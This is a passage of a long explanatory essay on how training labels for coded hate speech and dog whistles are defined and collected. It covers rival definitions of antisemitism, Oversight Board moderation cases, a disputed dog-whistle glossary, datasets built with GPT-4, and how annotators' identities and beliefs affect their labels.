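Both Jewish members of the town group read Frank's post as an attack. Cercas Curry and colleagues think such readers deserve more weight. They draw on standpoint theory, which holds that people can judge competently only within their own lived experience, and they doubt that any guideline can replace that experience. On this view, a majority vote gets the wrong answer when a few annotators who have experienced misogyny see it in a post but are outvoted by annotators who haven't. *The Nexus Document*, the Nexus Project definition of antisemitism behind the campus guide, starts from the related principle that Jews' claims of antisemitism deserve serious attention.

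Members of a group often disagree among themselves, which a later section covers. A harder problem is that two groups may each claim to be the target. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, many Jews heard the slogan "From the River to the Sea" as a threat to them. Others told Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, that calling the slogan antisemitic was inaccurate or "rooted in Islamophobia". An annotator told to believe the targeted group would get two opposite answers.

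The best reply is that paying "serious attention" to a group's reading doesn't require believing it. A developer can treat the reading as strong evidence about what a post conveys without letting it alone decide the label. To do this, the developer needs labels from several members of the group, along with their reasons, since a reader who recognises an old slander tells the developer more than one who is only upset. Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend recording offence under a separate label and letting annotators mark posts that they lack the experience to judge. They admit that developers may be unable to recruit the right people for every post, or even to know who the right people are.

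### What the post is likely to do

Platforms remove speech mainly to prevent harm, so a label could record the harm directly. This would cover accidental dog whistles as well as deliberate ones, because both please Frank's neighbour equally. Such a label also has some legal support. Administrative Law Matters' *Hate Speech at the Supreme Court of Canada* quotes *Whatcott*'s summary of its test, which is whether a reasonable person would consider the material "likely to expose" people to detestation and vilification.

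The most detailed version comes from the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN-backed guide to when advocacy of hatred becomes incitement. Its six factors are the context, the speaker's position, the intent to incite, the content and form of the words, how widely they spread, and the likelihood of harm. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, applied these factors in *Posts That Include “From the River to the Sea”* (2024).

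The text contains only some of those six. Frank's sentence may have little effect in a group of 300 neighbours, and a large one if a party leader says it the week after an attack on a synagogue. A classifier given only the words would receive the same input twice with two different labels, and could learn from the pair only to output an uncertain score. The effect may also change after annotation if a harmless post goes viral.

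These are good reasons not to base a text label entirely on effect, but effect can still be useful. Annotators can estimate how likely harm is without proving that it happened, provided they know who is speaking, to whom, and in what circumstances. Developers could also collect that estimate separately and combine it with the reading of the words when the platform decides what to do with the post, since by then it knows how far the post has spread. Reach alone is a weak basis for that decision. One of the posts in the Board's case had about 8 million views, and the Board held that this did not justify removal when the risk of harm was unclear.

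### Whether the post breaks a written rule

A company that moderates by a written policy has a practical reason to label its training data by that policy too. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, point out that it needs a model that applies the policy consistently, whatever annotators think of it. Outsiders can also read a written rule, find it unfair and campaign to change it, which they can't do with the private judgement of several hundred annotators.

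Critics can object that a rule only moves the argument to whoever writes it. Frank's platform bans "attacks in coded language", but that wording leaves open whether a man can attack someone in a code he does not know. To answer, the rule's author must choose among the four standards above. Real policies mix these standards. Meta's policy, when the Board reviewed it in 2024, defined hate speech by its content, as a direct attack on people for characteristics such as race or religion. It also used a test of effect, banning attacks on concepts or institutions only if they were likely to contribute to harm, intimidation or discrimination.

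Having the argument over what counts as hateful when writing the rule still has some value, because the company has it once, in the open, and every annotator then works from the result. If the rule changes, the company at least knows which labels to revisit, and some newer models can read the revised rule along with the post.

An annotator needs less outside evidence for this label than for the others, unless the rule requires it. But the annotator should record which clause the post breaks. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that annotators normally don't record which guideline they used, and proposes storing it with each label. Suppose two annotators both mark Frank's post as a breach, one under the ban on coded attacks and the other under a ban on insulting local businesses. Their labels match, so only the stored clauses would show that they disagree about the post.

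### Asking for opinions or applying a rule

Röttger and colleagues divide labelling projects into two kinds. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, as in an opinion survey. In prescriptive annotation, they put their own views aside and apply the one spelled out in the guidelines. The right choice depends on what the labels are for. A researcher who wants to know what women journalists regard as harassment needs descriptive labels, while an engineer who has to enforce a policy needs prescriptive ones.

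To show the difference, they randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 tweets. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which can be read the same way as Krippendorff's alpha.

| What the annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
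| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third row matters most in practice. A short definition did not improve agreement, and the annotators who received it tended to disagree about the same posts as those who gave their personal views. Apparently, they fell back on their own opinions. Labels collected with a two-sentence definition therefore probably record annotators' opinions, even if the developer believes she has set a standard.

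Disagreement among annotators means different things in descriptive and prescriptive projects. If four annotators in ten mark a post hateful in a descriptive project, the developer has learned that readers differ over the post, and "correcting" the four would erase that information. In a prescriptive project, the same split means that some annotators misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap, and the developer should find out which. If a dataset mixes the two approaches, nobody can tell whether a split reflects readers' differing views or a problem with the rule or its application.

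If ten annotators get a vague instruction, five might answer from personal feeling while the other five try to apply the platform's policy. Suppose the first post breaks the policy in a way few people mind, so four of the five applying the policy mark it hateful and nobody else does. The second is a crude joke that the policy allows, and only four of the five going by feeling mark it hateful. Each post gets four votes out of ten, so a majority vote labels both "not hateful", even though the first breaks the policy and most of the annotators going by feeling found the second hateful. Soft labels don't help, since both posts get 40%. Röttger and colleagues call such datasets an "undesirable middle ground" and say that most projects in the field had produced them.

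Röttger and colleagues hold that there is no single objective truth about what is hateful. Cercas Curry and colleagues object that, on this view, an annotator who sees nothing wrong with a racist stereotype is as right as one who recognises it. They think much of the recorded disagreement is really about offence. Their criticism is fair when descriptive labels are used as a verdict, but less so when the labels are used as a survey, which can show that many people miss a stereotype without endorsing their judgement. The two papers are closer on prescriptive labels. Cercas Curry and colleagues would like annotators to apply a shared social norm, but they concede that it may be impossible to write one down completely and unambiguously. Röttger and colleagues say the same of guidelines in general.

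High agreement in the second group shows that people can apply one detailed rule the same way. The tweets came from a general hate speech collection, so the experiment is weaker evidence about dog whistles, where annotators can know the rule and still miss the coded meaning. It also doesn't show what happens when informed people cannot agree on the rule.

### Three definitions of antisemitism

Antisemitism has several carefully written definitions, and they conflict. In 2016 the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) adopted one with eleven examples, seven of them about Israel. Many governments and universities have since adopted it too. Penslar (2022) reports in *Who's Afraid of Defining Antisemitism?* that Kenneth Stern, the definition's lead author, has explained that he and his colleagues developed it to help a European monitoring centre collect data. The Jerusalem Declaration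 and the Nexus Document appeared in 2021 as alternatives.

The three agree on much, including that it is antisemitic to hold Jews collectively responsible for what Israel does, or to present the myth of a Jewish world conspiracy as a claim about Israel. They disagree about double standards, as in this invented post: "Israel must stop selling weapons abroad. I don't ask that of any other country."

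IHRA's examples include demanding behaviour of Israel that one does not demand of any other democratic nation. The post fits, so an annotator who follows IHRA would at least flag it. Under the Jerusalem Declaration, criticism that reflects a double standard "is not, in and of itself, antisemitic", so the annotator would not label the post antisemitic unless something else in it or its context suggested antisemitism. Under the Nexus Document, the label depends on the writer's reason. Treating Israel differently solely because it is a Jewish state is antisemitic, but different treatment alone is not proof of antisemitism, since some people care about Israel more, and others pay it more attention because of its special relationship with the United States and the American aid it receives. The writer gives no reason, so an annotator who follows Nexus could not label the post without finding out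 more.

The American Jewish Committee defends IHRA's approach in *The Working Definition of Antisemitism*, which calls the examples about Israel the most useful part of the definition because they show where hostility to Israel turns into antisemitism. *What Nexus Gets Wrong and IHRA Gets Right With Antisemitism* (2021), an opinion piece in the Algemeiner, adds that the double-standards test predates both documents. The Israeli politician Natan Sharansky devised it, along with tests for demonising Israel and denying its legitimacy, and the US State Department used all three in 2010.

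Penslar replies that the comparison has no fair benchmark. He argues that no other democracy has occupied a territory for half a century and settled its own citizens there, so critics will naturally demand things of Israel that they do not demand elsewhere. He has also been an expert witness in Canadian hate speech prosecutions and found the IHRA definition hard to apply in full, because it does not make clear whether hostile but accurate statements count. Penslar belongs to the Nexus task force and is not neutral, but anyone can check his complaint about vagueness. IHRA introduces its examples as things that "could, taking into account the overall context" be antisemitic, so the annotator still has to decide.

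Each definition creates a problem for labelling. IHRA's would flag many people who have ordinary political reasons for singling out Israel. The Jerusalem Declaration's would miss some who single it out because it is Jewish but are careful never to say so. The Nexus Document handles both cases correctly in principle, but applying it requires evidence about motive that a post rarely contains. Three groups of annotators could each apply a different one of these definitions perfectly, with a kappa of 1 within each group, and still produce three different datasets, and hiring more annotators would not help the developer choose between them.

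### "From the River to the Sea"

The Oversight Board had to decide what Meta should presume when a phrase has several meanings. In November 2023 three Facebook users posted "From the River to the Sea", which refers to the land between the Jordan and the Mediterranean. One added the phrase as a hashtag to a comment, with hearts in the colours of the Palestinian flag. Another posted an image of watermelon slices arranged to form the phrase, with "Palestine will be free". The third reshared a Canadian organisation's statement of solidarity with Palestinians, which also condemned "Zionist Israeli occupiers". Other users reported all three posts, and Meta left them up.

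In September 2024 the Board upheld Meta's decisions. All its members agreed that these three posts broke no rule, since they expressed solidarity with Palestinians and neither called for violence nor praised Hamas. They disagreed about how Meta should treat the phrase in general.

The majority held that the phrase has no single meaning. Hamas put it in its 2017 charter, and some people use it to call for the destruction of Israel and the removal of its Jews. Others have used it since long before Hamas existed, and they may mean equal rights, a single state for both peoples, or an end to the war. The majority therefore rejected banning the phrase or removing it by default. It even rejected using the phrase to flag posts for review, which it said would hinder protected political speech. Posts that combine the phrase with a call for violence can still be removed for that call.

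A minority thought that the phrase's long history of other uses no longer made it ambiguous after 7 October, because a terrorist organisation had just acted on the violent reading. It thought Meta should presume that the phrase glorifies Hamas, and remove it, unless the post gives clear signs otherwise. Moderators would get guidance on those signs so that people could still use the phrase to show solidarity.

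The two sides would label most posts the same way, because most posts contain other clues. They disagree about the phrase on its own, which the majority would leave up and the minority would take down. Part of the disagreement is about how often people mean it violently. Researchers working for the Board counted about 1,400 English uses on Facebook in the six months before the attack and 82,082 from then until late March 2024. They found no posts that explicitly called for the death of Jews or supported the attack. This supports the majority less than it seems to, because the researchers could see only posts Meta had not already removed, and Meta gave the Board no figures on those it had.

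The other part is about which mistake is worse, and counting posts would not settle it. Public bodies have split in the same way. The US House of Representatives voted 377 to 44 to condemn the phrase as "an antisemitic call to arms", while a court in Münster, Germany, held that the phrase alone could not count as incitement because it has several meanings. The Nexus Project's campus guide agrees with the majority. It treats the phrase as antisemitic if it conveys a future in which Jews would be removed or made second-class citizens, but not if it conveys one in which everyone would have equal rights. It also warns against presuming the worst of ambiguous words without sufficient proof.

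A labelling guideline for coded speech needs to state a default of this kind. Otherwise, annotators will each choose their own default when the evidence doesn't settle the label, and the dataset will mix the majority's view with the minority's.

### The monkey emojis

Context had the opposite effect in the Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026). In the first case, a Brazilian user posted a film scene in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. The user labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid", added text about boys rising in Brazilian football, and captioned the post with a monkey emoji. In the second, someone in Ireland made a video condemning racist abuse of a black woman in the street, and a commenter replied by looking forward to "glorious fun" with all the monkeys out there, using emojis for the animals.

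Meta's classifier classified the Brazilian post as harmless. It failed to identify the Irish comment as English, so it took no action. Human reviewers left both up on appeal. Meta removed them in July 2025, after the Board had chosen the cases. The Board overturned the original decisions in February 2026.

The emoji is at least as ambiguous as the slogan. The Board looked at the 150 public posts with the most engagement that used it on each platform over a year. Most were about actual monkeys or were light-hearted jokes. In posts about black people, some users meant it as an insult, some were condemning racism, and others, who appeared to be black, used it about themselves. As in 2024, the Board read each post as a whole. This time the context left little doubt about the emoji's meaning, since football crowds have repeatedly aimed monkey chants at black players, and the Irish comment replied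 to a video about racism.

Meta's rule was also much more specific. It bans comparing people to animals on the basis of race and gives black people and apes as an example, and the internal guidance for reviewers lists the monkey emoji. When Meta's own experts looked at the posts, they agreed with the Board. The precise rule settled which label was right, but a classifier and several reviewers had still got it wrong. Meta blamed ambiguous context, incomplete reviews and misapplied guidance. A fault had also sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese.

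The Board told Meta to audit its classifiers' training data, keep it current and suited to each region, and include examples of hateful emoji use in all languages. Meta says in *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025, updated April 2026) that it is implementing this recommendation in full. It also says that it generally updates the data every day, drawing on user reports, and will consider sharing what it has learned with the Board in confidence. The Board will consider the recommendation met only when it has seen detailed audit results.

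Daily updates keep the posts current, but the quality of the labels depends on the people who supply them. Meta says its classifiers learn from thousands of human decisions, and until July 2025 the human decision on both of these posts was that they broke no rule.

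## Finding out whether an expression is coded in a given post

To label coded speech, a person or program has to know that an expression has a coded use and then decide whether the post uses it that way. A reviewer who has never seen anyone aim a monkey emoji at a black footballer can't apply Meta's rule to the Brazilian post, however precise the rule is. In the earlier example, Tom didn't know the coded use. Ruth did, but knowing it only got her to 38%.

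Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do both jobs much better than they did in 2023. But the answers in several of the main English-language datasets come from a single glossary, and people who know the expressions well dispute some of its entries.

### A glossary of 340 dog whistles

Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled the glossary from academic papers, news reports, blogs and wikis, including RationalWiki, whose volunteer writers openly mock the views they oppose. The glossary covers 340 English expressions, mostly American, with more than 1,000 spellings and variants. In the online version, the Allen Institute for AI's *Glossary of Dogwhistles*, each entry gives a coded meaning, an explanation from a source, and a real example with its speaker and date.

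The team labelled each expression by register, persona (such as antisemitic or evangelical) and type. Register separates expressions that a politician might use in a speech from those that began online. Type builds on Henderson and McCready's distinction between expressions that only signal who is speaking and expressions that also change the message. "Send me", a phrase from Isaiah that evangelical Christians recognise, is an example of the first kind. Expressions of the second kind may name a policy or value ("law and order", "family values"), refer to a group through a stereotype ("cosmopolitan"), or use one person to represent a group ("George Soros" for Jews).

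As a demonstration, the team counted racist dog whistles in speeches to the US Congress from 1920 to 2020. The expressions became more common from the civil rights era until the 1990s, as historians would expect. But the count included every use of each expression, whether or not it was coded.

### What early models knew

In the same 2023 paper, Mendelsohn and colleagues tested whether GPT-3, then a leading language model, knew the coded meanings. They asked it what each expression means, with or without a definition of "dog whistle" and with or without the word "secretly". One of the researchers then read all 5,760 answers. These are the shares that contained the coded meaning:

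| Prompt | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of "dog whistle" | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| With a definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

GPT-3 gave the coded meaning at least once for 80% of the expressions, so it had usually learned the meaning in training, but it rarely gave that meaning without a strong hint. A moderator can't give that hint without already suspecting the word. Every expression in the test came from the glossary, so the results don't show how often GPT-3 would have wrongly given an ordinary word a coded meaning. It did worse on expressions that began online, giving the coded meaning in 29% of answers, compared with 56% for those from political speech.

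The team also tested Perspective API, a Google tool that scores how likely readers are to find a text toxic. They took 237 hateful sentences with a blank for the targeted group and filled the blank with the group's ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle. The sentences scored lower on average with a dog whistle than with the group's name, although they were just as hostile.

Both results are now out of date. Google is shutting down Perspective, according to Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, and by 2024 newer models had overtaken the kind of crowd-workers that many hate speech datasets depend on. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* reports a test on 100 sentences, half of them containing a dog whistle. GPT-4 correctly judged whether one was present 85% of the time, compared with 67% for 62 crowd-workers. When the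 task also required picking out the meaning, the crowd-workers fell to 47%, while the best model, Google's Gemini, reached 74% after seeing a few worked examples.

### Separating coded from ordinary uses

Even 74% is too low for building a dataset automatically. The team behind *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* therefore gave the model the coded meaning and asked only whether each passage used it. They built their dataset, Silent Signals, in four steps:

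1. They searched Reddit comments from 45 controversial forums, and speeches to Congress since 1900, for expressions in the glossary. This produced about 7 million matches, most of which they left for later work.
2. For each expression, they gave GPT-4 a definition of "dog whistle", the glossary's coded meaning and ten passages containing the expression.
3. GPT-4 marked which of the ten used the expression in its coded sense and gave its reasons.
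4. They ran each request three times and kept a passage only if GPT-4 called it coded every time.

From about 100,000 matches, they obtained 16,550 coded examples of 298 dog whistles, four-fifths of them from Reddit.

The team checked the method on 124 passages that two of its members had labelled by hand. GPT-4's precision, the share of passages it marked as coded that really were, was about 96%. When the team checked 400 examples from the finished dataset, precision was only 85.3%. In about 17 of the roughly 59 errors, the expression was coded but had a different meaning from the one in the glossary. Some Reddit users, for instance, used "terrorists" for liberals, while the glossary lists it as a code for Muslims. In most of the other errors, people were discussing or criticising the coded meaning. If the same error rate holds throughout the dataset, about 2,400 of its 16,550 examples don't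 use the code as the glossary defines it.

The second check is the better guide to the dataset because it used passages that the method had selected. Neither check covers posts that divide informed readers. The two team members had thrown out the few passages they disagreed about, and three matching answers from GPT-4 show that one model is consistent, not that three people would agree. GPT-4 also saw only a single comment or three sentences of a speech, so it lacked the kind of evidence that moved Ruth from 38% to 95%.

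Requiring three matching answers also discards many real examples, which lowers recall, the share of all coded passages that a method finds. Silent Signals favors precision over recall, which suits a collection of examples but makes the dataset unsuitable for estimating how common coded speech is.

### Looking for codes that nobody has listed

Keyword searches can't find a code that is missing from the glossary. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) set up a test for programs that look for new codes. A program receives a large collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles that occur in it, and has to find the rest. The researchers used the Reddit part of Silent Signals, about 300,000 posts from the far-right network Gab, and 7 million tweets.

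Their own program, EarShot, is based on the idea that coded expressions appear in similar contexts. It converts every post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings have similar lists. For each post that contains a known dog whistle, it finds the most similar other post. A language model then identifies any dog whistles in the posts found this way. In a second version, a classifier first discards those that don't look hateful, and a simpler program extracts keywords from the rest.

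The results depend heavily on how common codes are in the collection. On the Reddit posts, all of which contain a dog whistle, the best version found 56% of the hidden expressions, and about 20% of its suggestions were correct. On Twitter, where most posts are harmless, one version found 60% of the hidden expressions, but less than 1% of its suggestions were correct. A more cautious version was correct in 10% of its suggestions but found only 1.5% of the hidden expressions. Older methods generally did worse.

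These scores may be too low, because Sasse and colleagues used the 2023 glossary as their answer key, so a real code missing from the glossary would count as an error. The expressions hidden from EarShot were already in the glossary, and the researchers admit that the language models may have seen it in training, which would make the scores too high. For now, such a program can give a human expert a list of suspected codes, but the expert has to reject most of them.

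### Asking experts

An expert can also start from the words a community uses unusually often. For *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist one. A statistical program picked out 3,050 words from each forum that seemed particular to it. Researchers who specialise in these groups and have doctoral-level training in sociology then read ten posts containing each word. They judged whether seeing someone use the word in a neutral setting would make them think that person more likely to belong to the group. They accepted 1,401 words from Incels and 399 from Stormfront.

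The question is good because the answer approximates how much a word changes the odds about the writer, which is what Ruth used in her calculation. It isn't about whether the word is hateful, and many in-group words aren't. For example, an incel who says he should "gymcel" means that he should exercise. But only one expert labelled each forum's full list. In a trial on 50 words per forum, the experts agreed well with one of the paper's authors (kappas of 0.76 and 0.79), but we can't tell from the final lists which words another expert would have rejected.

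de Kock and colleagues then asked Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to define 300 terms from each forum, and experts marked the answers. With only a general description of in-group language, 44.7% of its definitions of Incels terms were correct. With full instructions, the name of the forum and ten posts containing the term, 90.3% were. On Stormfront the best figure was about 74%, probably because its users rely more on acronyms and symbols, which a reader can't work out from the surrounding words. Example posts can also mislead. "Apache" has a second use in a joke about trans people, but all ten posts that the model received for it were about helicopters.

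### Searching the web for a consensus

In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply a different standard to Chinese internet slang, counting a new expression as toxic only if there is public consensus on its harmful meaning. "Android", for example, can be an insult for people with little money or taste, as opposed to Apple phone owners. The researchers gathered candidates from slang websites, earlier datasets and the social network Weibo, and looked each one up on Google. They used a language model, Qwen3-Max, to determine from the top nine results whether the term had a harmful use. The researchers and their colleagues then reviewed the model's decisions in two rounds and discussed the contested ones, which left 974 terms.

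"Consensus" is a strong word for this test, because a term passes if a harmful meaning appears on the first page of results, even if other results on that page contradict it. The method should work well for slang that nobody defends, but for a political phrase, a well-publicised accusation could pass for general agreement.

Cui and colleagues also trained a small model to search the web for unfamiliar terms. It caught 93% of 490 toxic sentences containing new slang. Among larger models without search, GPT-4o, from 2024, caught 56%, Qwen3-Max 86%, and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, from late 2025, 92%. Newer models generally did better, so models released since then probably recognise more terms. However, the test's 134 harmless sentences contain new slang with a harmless meaning, so the test doesn't measure how well a model can tell "Android" the insult from Android the phone.

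The Chinese results suggest that looking up terms helps. Without search, the small model's detection rate fell from 93% to 88%, and it gave wrong explanations for some correct verdicts, such as taking a pun that calls someone mentally ill for a remark about emotional coldness. Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025) oppose looking up terms. They argue in *ToxiFrench* that a model should infer toxicity from context, as human moderators do, because memorised knowledge goes out of date. When the model that helped label their French comments failed to recognise some names and acronyms, they called this an advantage. Context can show that a post is hostile, but often not what the code means, and a moderator who has to explain a decision needs to know both.

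### What a definition changes

Two recent studies of antisemitism tested whether giving a model a careful definition of the hatred it should look for improves its judgement.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets. Human annotators had labelled about 17% of the tweets antisemitic using the IHRA definition, one of the three rival definitions described earlier. Most models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, stayed the same or fell slightly when the models were told to follow the IHRA definition instead of their own idea of antisemitism. Adding the definition's full text and examples improved most models' scores but lowered those of two models. Neither of those two mentioned IHRA when asked to define antisemitism, so they may have seen less of the definition in training.

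A list of questions helped more. Patel and colleagues asked the models to break down the post, look for sarcasm, quotation or coded language, decide whether the writer was promoting antisemitism or drawing attention to it, compare the post with the definition, and judge the writer's attitude to Jews. The F1 of the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, rose from 0.57 with the full definition to 0.66 with these questions. When the researchers removed the questions one at a time, those about sarcasm, purpose and attitude mattered most, while most models seemed to do better without the one comparing the post with the definition. The three that mattered most all concern how the writer is using the words, which is the second of the two jobs.

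The models still made many mistakes. The researchers examined 260 posts that all eight models had got wrong. In 28% of them the error came from offensive language, tone or stereotypes, and in 25% it came from a quotation or news report. Every model flagged a tweet mocking conspiracy theories about Soros. They also all flagged a baseball fan's tweet about the player Kiké Hernández, whose name resembles a slur.

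Some of these errors may be in the human labels. One tweet said that the broadcaster France 24 had fired a Palestinian journalist for supporting her people and exposing Israel's crimes. The annotators labelled it antisemitic, but the models did not. The annotators could open links and read replies, while the models saw only the text. Patel and colleagues say that, for some of the missed posts, the text alone was not enough to justify the antisemitic label.

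Halevy and colleagues used GPT-4o and a small Llama model, both old by 2026, to study reports of antisemitic incidents rather than posts. The reports came from two American groups that monitor antisemitism, the AMCHA Initiative and the Anti-Defamation League. When GPT-4o classified reports by type of incident, giving it definitions of each type raised its F1 for hostile speech from 56% to 67%. For physical acts, such as vandalism, definitions did not help, but worked examples raised F1 from 56% to 66%.

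Definitions sometimes made models less accurate on the simpler question of whether an incident was antisemitic at all. GPT-4o recognised 98% of the Anti-Defamation League's incidents without definitions and 91% with them. The small Llama model wrongly flagged 13% of invented reports about harmless events, such as Passover meals and folk dance classes, when given definitions, compared with 2% without them.

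Halevy and colleagues also avoided the hardest cases. They kept only kinds of incident that both the IHRA definition and the Jerusalem Declaration treat as antisemitic, and dropped reports that concerned only hostility to Israel. That was a sensible way to get reliable labels, but the results don't show what effect a definition has when informed people disagree about it. A developer who adds a definition to a prompt should test it on disputed posts from her own data before assuming that it helps.

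### Where the glossary's judgements come from

The Allen Institute for AI glossary lists "sex-based rights" as a transphobic dog whistle with the coded meaning "trans people threaten women's rights". The entry's explanation comes from a blog post by David Allsopp, a critic of the people who use the phrase. He calls the phrase a wholesome-sounding slogan that covers "a whole raft of unpleasant bigotry". The entry's example is a 2020 tweet by the novelist J. K. Rowling about "hard won sex-based rights".

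Many people who use the phrase reject this reading and say they mean protections women have because of their sex, such as single-sex refuges, changing rooms and sports. Allsopp argues that equal rights cannot, by definition, depend on sex. But the British Equality Act, which he cites, allows single-sex services in some circumstances, so the phrase can have a plain legal meaning. His side can reply that campaigners mostly use it when they want to exclude trans women from those services, and that this harms trans women whatever the campaigners feel about them.

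Someone who uses "cosmopolitan" to mean "Jewish" is hiding their meaning, and a reader who learns the code finds out what they meant. The dispute over "sex-based rights" is different. Many people who use the phrase say openly that some demands made for trans people conflict with women's rights, which is close to the supposedly secret meaning. Both sides know how the other understands the phrase. They disagree about whether the view it expresses is bigoted, and decoding the phrase can't settle that.

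Later work already uses the entry, as "sex-based rights" is one of the 298 expressions in Silent Signals. An invented comment might read, "My mother's generation won our sex-based rights, and the council should ask women before it changes the swimming pool." Under the Silent Signals method, the prompt would give GPT-4 the glossary's coded meaning as fact. GPT-4 could answer that this comment does not use the phrase that way, but it would not be asked whether the glossary is right. If it answered "coded" three times, the comment would enter the dataset as a transphobic dog whistle, and an engineer could train a hate speech classifier on it. Sasse and colleagues took the answers for their Reddit test from the same list, so a program that left the phrase out would score lower.

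Ten annotators might split evenly over the swimming pool comment, and a developer who kept their votes could see the split. In the Silent Signals method, nobody votes on individual comments, so a soft label can't recover the disagreement. The ground truth is one critic's judgement, but the label doesn't indicate this.

Other entries have similar problems. The glossary gives "school choice" the coded meaning "racial segregation in schools" and illustrates it with a speech in which Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, praised the state's school choice programmes. It lists "secure the border" as code for keeping out Latinos. It also lists "absent fathers" as racist, and its example is a radio interview in which Senator Rand Paul said that the problem "goes across racial boundaries". A reader can't tell from the entry whether Paul meant this or was using the deniability that dog whistles provide.

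Mendelsohn and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They warn that the ordinary meaning of many entries may be more common than the coded one, and that treating every expression as either a dog whistle or not is a simplification. They are also outsiders to nearly all the groups whose language they list, and hostile to many of those groups. They would have liked insiders to check the entries, but insiders have little reason to give away a code. That is a good reason not to expect help from white supremacists, but a weaker reason to leave out people who use a phrase in public campaigns and explain at length what they mean by it.

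Those explanations can't settle the matter alone, since people who use a code also deny using it. Some entries have better evidence. Ismail White's experiment supports the coded reading of "inner city", and some far-right groups have explained their own number codes. Data on who uses a phrase is weaker evidence. The team found that most racial dog whistles in Congress had become more typical of conservative speakers over time, but so would any phrase that became a conservative slogan, coded or not.

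The glossary would be a safer source of labels if each entry stated what kind of evidence supports it and included any explanation of the phrase that its users have published. Developers could then let a model label posts that contain well-documented codes. For an entry such as "sex-based rights", they could show annotators both the glossary's explanation and the users' own, and collect each annotator's judgement separately.

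## Choosing annotators: what identity, beliefs and knowledge change

The choice of annotators will partly determine whether the swimming pool comment about "sex-based rights" is labelled hateful. Volunteers at a trans charity would probably label it differently from volunteers at a women's refuge, though people within each group might disagree. Researchers have measured such differences by comparing annotators' labels with their race, gender, politics and beliefs. They have paid less attention to what annotators know, which matters more for coded speech than for open abuse.

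### Beliefs and politics

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) ran two online studies with American participants for *Annotators with Attitudes*. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people but contained no slurs. One writer asks "Where is white history month?" and another complains of not getting government benefits "just for being white". The other ten posts were harmless, five written in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans) and five containing swear words.

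The participants then answered questions about seven attitudes. The researchers measured "racist beliefs" with an established questionnaire on resentment towards minorities and denial of racial inequality. This is how five of the traits correlated with rating the anti-Black posts as racist, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

| Participant's trait | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Thinks hate speech does harm | 0.53 |
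| Altruism | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
| Thinks offensive speech should be free | −0.47 |
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |

Racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings, a share calculated by squaring the correlation. Race mattered much less. Black participants rated the posts' offensiveness 3.85 out of 5 on average and white participants 3.59, and the two groups' ratings of racism did not differ reliably.

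The study's figure of a third is larger than it would be in an ordinary dataset, partly because each person's score is an average over five posts, which evens out reactions to any single post. The questionnaire also overlaps with the posts. Someone who reports resenting what they see as special treatment for minorities comes close to saying that the complaint about benefits isn't racist.

The effect was reversed for posts in African American English, which people with more racist beliefs rated as slightly more racist. The correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The researchers had expected white participants to find the dialect more offensive than black participants did, but found no reliable difference.

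The second study was closer to how developers build datasets. Sap and colleagues took 571 posts from existing collections and had two white conservatives, two white liberals and two black participants rate each one. People with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, especially posts containing a slur that many black Americans have reclaimed. A classifier trained mainly on conservatives' labels would therefore tend to pass more attacks on black people and flag more of their harmless posts.

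In both studies, annotators gave their personal opinions. Detailed rules reduced disagreement in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, so they should also reduce the influence of beliefs, though they may not remove it. Sap and colleagues point out that other researchers have found bias against African American English even in datasets whose annotators followed detailed definitions.

### Annotators from the targeted group

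People whom a post attacks may notice things that others miss. To test this, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 comments from news sites, two-thirds of which were chosen because they mentioned one of the two groups.

The average differences were small. The odds of a control rater calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of an LGBTQ rater. If LGBTQ raters called 20% of comments toxic, control raters would call 19.3% toxic. African American raters did not differ reliably from the control pool on toxicity, but they were more likely to see threats and slightly less likely to see insults.

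Disagreements in both directions offset each other in these averages. On about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's average toxicity score differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of those comments, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of the comments on which the averages matched. Some of these differences are due to chance, because a single rating can noticeably shift an average of five, and a second control pool would have shown how many. The recruiting company also accepted only people who scored at least 75% on a test with set answers, which may have excluded people with unusual views.

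Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, looked at more groups, using a dataset in which 8,472 people had given about 136,000 labels to social media posts. For each of 29 traits, such as a religion or an age group, they compared annotators who shared the trait with a post's target against annotators who didn't. Annotators who shared the trait gave harsher labels for ten traits, milder labels for six, and labels that didn't reliably differ for the other thirteen.

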